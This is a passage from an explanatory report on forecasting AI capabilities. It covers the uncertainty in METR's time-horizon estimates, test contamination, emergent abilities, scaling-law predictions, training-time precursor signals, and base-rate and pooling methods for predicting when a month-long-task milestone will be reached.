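
METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing a random sample of task families, tasks and runs and refitting the success curve. If a sample leaves out most of the long tasks that the model failed, few failures remain to lower the curve at the long end, so it crosses 50% far beyond the longest task. The lower bound stays fairly stable because there are plenty of short tasks.

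Adding long tasks narrows the interval, but in this case the improvement was short-lived. Version 1.1 lowered the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Opus 4.6 came out the next month, and its interval was wider than Opus 4.5's had been on the old suite.

Near the ceiling, the estimate also depends more on how the analyst fits the curve. METR (2026) explains in a March 20 note on its modeling assumptions that the mistake it had corrected was a penalty on steep curves. The penalty made every success curve too shallow, which inflated the 50% horizons of strong models. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent strong models by up to 20%.

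In an experiment in the same note, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures let the curve fall more steeply.

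METR then tried a range of other reasonable curves. For recent models, some of these lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%, which would delay the one-month milestone by two and a half months at the faster pace and a little over four months at the slower one. Most of the curves gave estimates within the published intervals. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

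METR posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours on May 8, 2026, the day it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. A forecaster can still use a result in that range as evidence that the horizon is probably long, but shouldn't fit a line through it as if it were as exact as the earlier points.

The suite introduced in November 2026 has much longer tasks, so it can measure longer horizons, but it also changes what METR is measuring. Newsroom America reports that some of the tasks depend on judgment, and Kinniment and colleagues present the results as evidence about capabilities relevant to speeding up AI research. A model's horizon on this suite may therefore differ from its horizon on version 1.1, and joining the two series requires comparing the results of models tested on both. A definition of the one-month milestone that refers to "METR's tasks" should also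 name the version.

### Errors in the human times

Any error in the measured time people need for the tasks carries over into the time horizon. METR compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and found that about 80% of individual times fall within a factor of three of the true length. If four people succeed, their average should usually be within a factor of 1.7. Where METR used an expert's estimate instead, the corresponding factor is four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that the easy version of the contributor's task was listed at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

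Random errors in the task times probably inflate the horizons of models near the top of the suite and hardly affect those of weaker models. Some tasks are labeled as among the longest only because the person timed was slow or the expert guessed high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter on average than their labels suggest.

To estimate the size of the effect, METR added noise to the human times, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers this estimate rough and could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. A simpler check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

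The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler points partly the other way. METR counts only successful human attempts, but a person giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. There is a case for leaving them out, since people often fail at a task for reasons that have little to do with its length. Accounting for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

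Doubling times stayed about the same in that reanalysis even when a systematic timing error moved all the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The inflation that METR describes is a bigger problem for a short trend because it mainly affects the latest models. Suppose the horizon appears to double three times in a year, but the last estimate should be 36% lower. The true growth is then about 2.4 doublings, and the doubling time is 5.1 months instead of 4. In a longer series with more models, one such error changes the estimated doubling time much less.

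### Training for the test

Even if the test stays the same, its scores can become misleading when developers train models on the tasks or close imitations. About 15% of METR's version 1.1 tasks are public, with a request not to train on them. When METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks, most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

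That looks suspicious, but it may have an innocent explanation. Nearly all of the difference came from a few public tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time on four of them, and Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. The tasks are also optimization problems, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at in general. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can move the estimate. Even so, the gap between 7 and 12 hours equals three months of progress at the faster pace and five at the slower.

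Training on similar tasks is much more common and harder to detect. Epoch AI notes that AI companies have explicitly targeted programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. A model trained this way really is better at such tasks, so a milestone defined on METR's suite remains valid. But the training can make the horizon a misleading guide to other kinds of work. A critic writing in Transformer asserts that the leading companies aggressively fine-tune for METR's tasks and for the other benchmarks that show similar trends. If so, the agreement between those benchmarks is weak confirmation of the trend. There is little public evidence on how much of this training takes place.

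METR's January revision, which added 73 tasks and removed 15, is a small test of whether developers had trained their models narrowly on the old suite. If they had, the newer models should have looked worse after the revision, but all five in the comparison got longer horizons. This is only mild evidence against narrow training, because the added tasks came from the same collection as many of the old ones. Tasks written after a model's release, by people who didn't contribute to that collection, would be a stronger test.

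## Predicting an ability that no model yet shows

A fair, unchanged test can still be useless for forecasting if every model scores zero, as with METR's request for new AI evaluations. Meanwhile, models may be getting better at the separate parts of the task.

Suppose a task has ten steps, and one wrong step spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time completes the task 0.1% of the time (0.5^10). At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% per step it succeeds 60% of the time. An evaluator who gives the 50% model 100 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no successes.

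Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model's failure rate per step starts at 50% and halves every year. Over three years, its success rate on the whole task goes from 0.1% to 6%, then 26%, then 52%. Someone who counts only finished tasks sees almost nothing at first and then rapid progress, even though scoring each step would show steady improvement throughout. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that mistakes can't be corrected. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better.

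### Emergent abilities and the mirage argument

Researchers call an ability *emergent* if small models lack it, large ones have it, and extending the small models' scores would not have predicted it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most such jumps come from how researchers score answers. A model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), falls smoothly as models grow. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer needs L correct tokens, its accuracy is roughly p^L, so accuracy on long answers can jump even when p rises smoothly.

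"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether an ability's sudden appearance depends on how it is scored, using arithmetic problems and OpenAI's older GPT-3 models. When only a perfect answer counted, the ability appeared suddenly in the largest models. When the score was the number of wrong tokens, the same answers improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on perfect answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that others had labeled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

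The argument is a good reason for forecasters to look for a finer score before calling an ability unpredictable. But people usually care about the all-or-nothing result, and converting the finer score into that result magnifies errors. If the true success rate per step is between 75% and 85%, success on the ten-step task could be from 6% to 20%.

Some jumps also remain when performance is scored on a continuous scale. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams using the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Performance still didn't improve until the loss fell below a certain point. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks among those that remain discontinuous.

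A smooth score may still be hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined each step in the scoring of multiple-choice questions in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). On a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. After they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options, that was true of just 40%. The Brier score, a smooth measure based on squared errors, did no better, and plain accuracy did worse. These scores are harder to predict because they also depend on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option, which fluctuates as models grow.

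Whether a model learns an ability can also depend on luck in training. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to add, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its data. At many sizes the runs split into two groups: some models could add longer numbers than they had trained on, and the others mostly failed. The split remained under a smooth error measure. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but a chart with one run per size could show either a sudden jump or a steady rise. Developers of frontier models rarely have more than one run per size. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both the chance that the next model will learn the ability and how good it will be if it does.

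### Finer scores and many attempts

If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, one way to find out is to make tens of thousands of attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, sampled answers to each question until one or two passed, with a limit of about 100,000. The number of passes divided by the number of attempts estimates the success rate P. They then fitted

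P = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model). This is the mirage argument in another form: the loss on each token falls as a power of model size, and the tokens' probabilities multiply. If the formula holds, log(−log P) plotted against log N is a straight line.

They trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, fitted the line to those up to 1.5 billion, and predicted the success rate of the 2.4-billion model. One version of the fit used the average over all questions, and another fitted a separate curve to each question:

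| Task | Actual | Predicted from the average | Predicted question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs, series 1 | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Writing short programs, series 2 | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Understanding dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The best prediction differs from the actual value by 0.05% and the worst by 21%. Even the worst is impressive for success rates this low, but the held-out model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest one in the fit.

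The formula also failed on a set of eight tasks that require a model to learn an unusual pattern from examples. On five, success grew faster and faster compared with the straight line, and on the other three the smallest models never succeeded within the limit. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step in a chain follows the formula, success on the whole chain grows more slowly than the formula predicts, so a chain of steps can't explain the acceleration. They suspect that a model may contain two ways of solving a task, and that the initially weaker one improves faster and eventually takes over. If so, the ability would appear earlier than a line fitted before the takeover predicts.

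*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs fewer attempts. The usual shortcut is to measure how often at least one of a few attempts succeeds, then extend a straight line on a log-log chart. The paper shows that this treats overlapping estimates as independent and often fits the wrong part of the curve. The new method estimates how success rates vary across problems, using a beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1), and makes more attempts at the hard problems. With 10,000 attempts in total, its predictions came closer than earlier methods to the results of 10,000 attempts per problem. But the method assumes that every problem has some chance of success, so it can't distinguish a problem the model solves very rarely from one it can't solve. It also assumes that a model doesn't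 learn from its earlier attempts, though agents often do. It predicts what today's model would do with more attempts, so forecasting a future model still requires a relation like Hu and colleagues'.

Repeated attempts are far too expensive for month-long projects. At a success rate of 0.1%, an evaluator needs 1,000 attempts on average to see one success. At the $25,000 limit per attempt suggested earlier, 1,000 attempts would cost up to $25 million for one task.

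Scoring the stages separately takes much less work. An evaluator could start the model at each stage with the previous work done correctly, then multiply the stages' success rates. With ten equally hard stages, a 50% chance of completing the whole project requires about a 93% chance on each stage. The evaluator can test this method on two-day projects, which models sometimes finish. If the multiplied rates give 30% and the model achieves 45%, it is probably repairing some of its mistakes, and the estimate for month-long projects should allow for that.

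Another fine-grained score uses an expert's record of solving a problem. The evaluator runs the model over the record once and computes measures from the model's predictions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) finds that such measures can rank models on hard science and programming problems, including models and tasks not used to develop them. A ranking helps in choosing between models, but it doesn't show when one of them will succeed.

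### Fine-tuning smaller models

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned model starts to score above chance at a stage of training where an ordinary model still scores at chance. The more examples it gets, the earlier this happens. So they measured how the starting point moves with the number of examples, and extrapolated the trend down to the handful that fit in an ordinary prompt.

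They describe a model's score with a flat line that bends upward:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss in its original training, B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. They let E depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

The inputs were versions of one 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training, each fine-tuned on different amounts of data. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were held out to show where the ability actually appeared. On all four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and grammar, the predicted E was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true value.

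Snell and colleagues then removed the most advanced saved versions to see how early the method worked. On general knowledge, it could predict the ability from models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show it. The factor was 3.9 on mathematics, but only 2.3 on grammar and 1.9 on common sense. If the compute used for frontier models grew fourfold a year, these factors would give between six months and a year of warning. For comparison, they cite OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which used models with a thousandth of the compute but covered tasks where the small models already had some success.

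They also tested the method on APPS, a harder set of programming problems. Even the largest of Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. The method predicted that a model trained the same way would start to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this because no such model was available. The example also shows that 0.1 nats is a generous tolerance. The predicted starting point was 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, or more than four times its size, so an error of 0.1 nats would correspond to a factor of more than two in size.

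Applying the method to month-long projects would require hundreds of successful examples, and developers would have to fine-tune their own unreleased models. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. They also don't know why fine-tuning makes abilities appear in less capable models, so it is hard to say when the method will stop working.

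### Inferring an ability from many public models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoid training anything. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard benchmarks and reduced them to three numbers per model, which together account for about 97% of the variation. The first is close to general ability, and the others mostly reflect reasoning and programming. The method resembles a capabilities index with three scores instead of one. They then fitted

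error = h × σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + a)

where S₁ to S₃ are a model's three numbers, σ is the same S-shaped function as in the time-horizon formula, and the fit chooses the other values. Within a model family, the numbers rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so a forecaster can convert planned compute into a predicted score.

They fitted the formula to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones, using four BIG-Bench tasks that others had called emergent. For two arithmetic tasks, they limited the fitting set to even weaker models because too many of the original ones could already do the arithmetic. The predictions had much smaller squared errors than predictions from compute alone. In May 2024 they published their formulas in advance, and in September they reported that these remained accurate on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The formula also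 predicted the results of agents, although the strongest models held out for that test were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 on another.

Later results are more mixed. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the method's average squared error was 0.91 on the data used for fitting and 1.47 on held-out data. That is far better than the 3.56 from a formula based only on model size, but a model with a more detailed structure of abilities did better still, at 1.16.

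Ruan and colleagues' method also needs some models that score above chance. They were often able to find the turning point from models only slightly above chance, but the formula can't be fitted if every score is zero. The method could work for predicting when models will reach the one-month horizon, since models have long had measurable horizons on METR's tasks, but it could not have predicted when models would produce useful evaluation designs.

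The relation between compute and scores can also change over time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied about 7,000 versions of models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve that 98% of models at a given level of compute should fall below, then checked the curve on models from the next period. On four benchmarks, the share below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics, more of the newer models scored above the curve than the expected 2%. Many periods were only three months long, and the test compared models only at levels of compute that both periods covered, so even the four good results don't show that the curves can predict the scores of larger models.

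### How often these relations fail

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) provides the clearest count of failures. The paper re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related performance to loss, and finds smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, were very noisy, showed no trend or suddenly jumped.

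Small choices also changed the result. The ranking of two sets of training data on one reading task reversed when the researchers measured loss on code instead of web text. Of the ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies, three had clearly different trends in each. One of the three showed no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. A forecaster with a few similar models could easily mistake such a result for a lack of progress.

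A forecaster who picks one task and assumes a smooth relation should expect to be wrong fairly often. But the 39% isn't a failure rate for forecasts of frontier AI, because the models were small, both studies could share the same flaws, and averages over many tasks tend to be smoother than single tasks.

A follow-up study suggests that poor training causes some of the irregularity. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether loss itself is predictable in models with as few as 4 million parameters. They found no reliable relation with 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to their settings. Loss can therefore still be predicted from small models, but the researchers warn that small errors add up when the curve is extended.

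The study did not repeat the count of 46 tasks, and it reports mixed results from attempts to predict task performance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which trains a neural network to learn the relation instead of assuming a formula, also calls reliable prediction an open challenge.

### A precursor inside the training run

The methods so far compare finished models or saved versions of them. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, instead watches one model during training and predicts the training step at which it will acquire an ability.

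The ability is *induction*, here meaning the use of an earlier passage to predict its repetition. When a random string of words begins to repeat, a model with this ability can predict the rest from the first occurrence. Models usually learn this quite suddenly. The precursor is a *previous-token head*, a part of the network that attends to the token just before the current one. Induction needs this information to find what followed the current token when it last appeared. Howe's alarm goes off when a score for previous-token attention in the first layer reaches 0.10.

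He trained 30 small two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds. They acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of the training time before acquisition. The order of the alarms matched the order in which the models acquired the ability almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on loss matched the order equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

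Howe used 15 of the 30 runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, with a target coverage of 90%. The interval contained the true step in all 15 remaining runs. This is encouraging, but it would still be fairly likely if the true coverage were 90%, and not very surprising if it were 85%. Comparing the interval's width with that of an ordinary guess is more informative. Someone who knew the settings but ignored the precursor would need an interval about 1,750 steps wide to cover all 30 runs.

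A warning is also only useful if it doesn't go off when the ability isn't coming. Howe therefore trained 18 models that could not acquire induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of them set off the warning, but 18 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. Many of these cases were also easy tests, because models trained without repetition had no use for a previous-token head and never formed one.

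Howe fixed the whole rule before the blind tests and applied it once to new runs. The interval contained the true step in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetitive text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. The rule raised no false alarms in the three blocked runs in each test.

Howe then tried to make the rule fail. He designed a language in which looking at the previous token is useful even without repetition, and trained 10 more models that could not acquire induction. The rule gave a false alarm in all 10. A stricter rule, which also required the first signs of copying behavior at the same moment, gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. By the end of the project, Howe had 33 blocked runs, and the stricter rule had given no false alarms in either type of language. The original alarm can therefore show that a useful part has formed, but not that the model will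 use it for induction.

The fixed warning time also failed. Halving the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, made the gap between the alarm and the ability 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came after a fairly constant fraction of the steps needed for the ability to appear, with a median of 84%. Howe used this to propose a new rule, that the ability appears at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step number of the alarm. The rule held in all five new runs. It is more general than the fixed warning time but less precise. After an alarm at step 5,000, it predicts a range 1,250 steps wide instead of 300.

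### From small runs to frontier development

Some evidence suggests that the order of events holds outside Howe's artificial languages. In public models from three families, the previous-token head appeared before induction, and an early version of one model had the head but not induction. But we can't tell from these models whether the timing rule works for individual runs, because there is usually only one run per set of settings.

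Frontier developers have the same problem, but they can't train 30 copies of a model to calibrate an interval, and they change their methods between models. They also have no matching runs in which the ability is impossible, so they can't measure false alarms. Most importantly, researchers already knew what induction depends on, but nobody has a comparable account of how a model becomes able to finish a month-long project. That ability probably depends on many skills, later training and the software around the model.

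Even a rule that transferred perfectly would give only a short warning. If a training run acquired an ability on day 90, an alarm 84% of the way there would come on day 76, two weeks earlier. That could be enough time to schedule extra tests before release, but not to develop a new safeguard. The rule also can't predict when a developer will start the run that succeeds, which is most of what a forecaster needs to estimate when a model will reach the one-month horizon.

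Howe did all this work alone, on one graphics card, and kept his advance predictions in his own public record. He reports many failures, including a probe on another kind of model that seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed its confirmation test. A developer could copy the most useful part of the design without training a frontier model many times. It could train small models that can't acquire the ability it worries about and see how often the supposed warning sign appears anyway.

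## Starting from base rates and a few past cases

The methods so far all measure a rare success, a smaller model with some of the ability, or a training run in progress. Often a forecaster has none of these. For example, outsiders know only that the designs models produced for METR's request for new AI evaluations were not useful. The forecaster can still use the number of failures, how long comparable achievements took, and how fast comparable technologies improved.

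### Counting failures

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start. The chance of another sunrise is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). For an event that has not happened in any of n trials, the same rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) on the next trial.

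*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. AI research is usually dated from 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. The rule gave a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

Davidson thinks this is too high, because in 1956 the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%, and if it lasts two years, it falls to 83%.

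His solution is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, p. In the simplest version, the chance on the next trial after n failures is

1/(n + 1/p)

which is Laplace's rule when p is one half. It follows that the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1/p − 1). Davidson calls the result a *semi-informative prior*. A prior is a probability that someone holds before taking some further evidence into account, and this one is semi-informative because p can reflect what is known about similar projects.

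Suppose that ten frontier models in a row, released over two years, have failed to design a useful evaluation:

| First-trial chance (p) | Chance that the next model succeeds | Chance that one of the next ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 8.3% | 48% |
| 1/20 | 3.3% | 26% |
| 1/100 | 0.9% | 8% |

Every row has the same ten failures, so the differences come entirely from p. When p is small, the failures hardly change the estimate. At p = 1/100, all ten lower the chance per model only from 1% to 0.9%.

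The choice of trial also matters, but only if the pace of trials changes. At five models a year, a first-trial chance of 1/20 per model is equivalent to about 21% for the first year. Counting by years then gives the same 26% chance of success over the next two years as counting by models. But if developers release 20 models in those two years instead of ten, counting by models gives 41%, while counting by years still gives 26%. The forecaster therefore has to decide whether success depends mainly on time, the number of models, or something else, such as compute.

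This decision made a large difference for AGI. Davidson's central value for p was 1/300 per calendar year, which gives a 4% chance by 2036. The chance rose to 8% when he counted growth in researchers' work instead, and to 15% when he counted growth in training compute, because he expected both to grow quickly. The compute figure also reflects a later starting date. His overall estimate was 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

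The general formula is 1/(1/p + n/v), where p is the starting estimate, n is the number of failures, and v sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. If p is 1/100, then 50 failures lower the chance to 1/150 when v is 1, to 1/600 when v is 0.1, and only to 1/105 when v is 10. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Fifty failures are not very surprising for something with a 1% chance, so they shouldn't cut the estimate to a sixth, as they do when v is 0.1.

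None of this accounts for how close the failures came to succeeding. The formula also assumes that the chance of success per trial never changes, although later AI models are usually better. Davidson compared the formula with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The chance of success started out much lower in that model, but after a few decades the two agreed to within a factor of two. Two years of failed evaluation designs is far too short a record for that agreement to be very reassuring.

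### Choosing comparable cases

A *reference class* is a set of past cases that resemble the target in a relevant way. Davidson used four reference classes to choose p. For the first, he listed 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years. These gave a p between 1/300 a year on a conservative reading and 1/50 on an optimistic one. The second was technologies that transformed work and society, which are so rare that he put p for AGI below 1/130. The third was everything that scientists are now trying to build. If p were above about 1/100, the same reasoning would predict an implausible number of transformative technologies in the next decade. The fourth was notable mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any year. This class had the best data, but he considered it the least relevant.

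He weighed these by judgment and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He says one could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction.

The list of 11 achievements contains only successes, so it leaves out any project that scientists pursued for a century without result. Davidson tried to allow for this in his conservative estimate. A safer method is to write down the rule for including cases before looking up how they turned out. For evaluation design, the rule might be "every type of task on which all frontier models scored zero when someone first tested them, between 2019 and 2024". The reference class then includes tasks that models still fail.

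The forecaster should also rate each case's similarity to the target before looking up the outcome, since they may otherwise rate the convenient cases as more similar. Suppose five cases get similarity ratings of 8, 6, 5, 4 and 2, and models succeeded within two years on the ones rated 8, 4 and 2. Weighting the cases by similarity gives a 14/25, or 56%, chance of success within two years. Leaving out the case rated 8 lowers it to 35%, and leaving out the one rated 6 raises it to 74%. With so few cases, the forecaster should report that range along with the 56%. If a colleague's list of cases gives 20%, it is better to report both figures and explain why they differ than to publish the average, 38%, which neither of them believes.

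Some evidence suggests that this kind of procedure helps. Green (2004), in *Structured analogies in forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight real conflicts. Experts who used their unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, hardly better than chance. Others listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated how similar each was, and matched each one's outcome to a possible outcome of the target conflict. An administrator then derived forecasts from their answers, and these were right 46% of the time. When the experts had thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience with the closest one, the forecasts were right 60% of the time, though such experts may have known more to begin with. Working together didn't improve accuracy. The experts were choosing among a few possible decisions, which is easier to score than a date, so the result may not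 carry over fully to technology.

### How often technologies jump

A forecaster with no trend may still want to know how likely sudden progress is. The research group AI Impacts studied historical cases in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The researchers searched for technologies that seemed to have improved abruptly, found data on 38 trends in about 21 areas, and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity has been growing by two units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

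Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. About 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. Nuclear weapons, for instance, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound for similar trends, because it searched for jumps.

The count also depends on the curve fitted to earlier progress. The tonnage of British warships had 11 jumps of between 10 and 100 years when measured against a linear or exponential curve, but none of more than ten years against an accelerating, hyperbolic one. The choice of quantity matters too. For example, nuclear weapons do not seem to have clearly improved the cost-effectiveness of explosives. Large jumps appeared in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, but in none of the six that came closer to measuring what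 the product was for. Six trends are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a forecaster should probably expect fewer jumps in a broad measure of usefulness than in a narrow technical one.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* separately estimates a base rate, and a reply from the AI Impacts side shows that the number is unsettled. The two projects overlapped on a few technologies. AI Impacts had found three of the seven that the other list called plausibly big jumps, or about 43%, which suggests that 32% is too low. But the reply points out that some categories are as broad as robotics and others as narrow as condoms. A broad category contains many technologies and needs only one jump to count, so the rate for a single technology could be much lower.

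A more basic problem with using these figures for the one-month question is that the study measures jumps in years of progress, while METR's time horizon doubles in months. Taken at face value, 1.4% per data point gives about a 13% chance of a large, robust jump among the next ten frontier models. But even at the slower pace of one doubling every seven months, ten years of progress would take a 10-hour horizon to about 1.4 million hours, or some 700 years of full-time work. An overnight jump from 10 hours to one month would equal only 16 to 28 months of progress, too small for the study to count. For the same reason, it is only mildly reassuring that AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in chess programs or in AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system. To learn how often AI jumps by a year or two, someone would have to repeat the study on AI benchmarks with a much lower threshold.

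The base rate of large jumps doesn't apply to first successes. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes changes from zero to one, because they happen once to everything that starts at zero. A model's first useful evaluation design would be such a change, so the rarity of large jumps is no reason to expect it to come late.

### Borrowing a growth rate from earlier technologies

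Two or three measurements of a new indicator give only a rough growth rate, and there is no standard way to improve it. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) screened about 5,500 articles and found only 25 relevant studies of trend extrapolation. They note that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best. One sensible option is *pooling*, which combines the new measurements with the growth rates of earlier technologies.

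The forecaster needs four numbers. Let x be the growth rate that the new data suggest and s its standard error. Let μ be the average rate among earlier technologies and τ the standard deviation of their true rates. If both kinds of variation follow normal distributions, the best combined estimate is

w × x + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Suppose that earlier AI indicators doubled twice a year on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and that the first few results on a new indicator suggest four doublings a year, with a standard error of 1.2. The weight on the new estimate, w, is then 0.64/(0.64 + 1.44), or 0.31, and the combined estimate is 2.6 doublings a year. At that rate, the four doublings from a 10-hour horizon to one month would take 18 months, compared with 12 months at four doublings a year. If results from more models leave the new estimate at four but reduce its standard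 error to 0.4, w rises to 0.8. The combined estimate then rises to 3.6 doublings a year, and the wait falls to about 13 months.

τ is hard to estimate. The earlier rates are estimates too, and their errors make them look more varied than they are. If their standard deviation is 1.0 and each has a standard error of 0.6, then τ is √(1.0² − 0.6²), or 0.8, as in the example. But with only five earlier indicators, a 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9. At 0.6, measurement error could explain all the differences and the new data should get no weight, while at 2.9 the new data should get 85% of the weight. With 20 earlier indicators, the weight would lie between 13% and 55%.

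In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used historical data on 53 technologies, as *Technological Parasitism* (2019) recounts. They assumed that the logarithm of each technology's cost changes at an average rate with random shocks, and that both the rate and the typical size of the shocks differ between technologies. They scaled each technology's forecast errors to its volatility so that they could combine the errors and see how quickly forecasts worsen as they extend further into the future. A forecaster can use that pattern for a technology whose own record is too short to show it.

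Pooling assumes that the new case belongs with the old ones. Few technologies have improved as fast as METR's time horizon has grown, so pooling with batteries and solar panels would probably make an estimate of AI progress much too low. Earlier AI benchmarks are a closer match, but they share developers and often models, so five of them provide less information than five unrelated technologies would.

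Companies have the same problem when they forecast sales of a new product. Many use the Bass model, in which some people buy on their own initiative and others because earlier buyers influence them. If F is the share of the eventual market that has already bought, the share that buys per year is

(a + b × F) × (1 − F)

where a is the strength of independent buying and b that of imitation. A few early sales can't determine a, b and the size of the market, so forecasters often take starting values from earlier products. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of such models, traces this approach back to 1984 and reports uses from consumer electronics to medicines.

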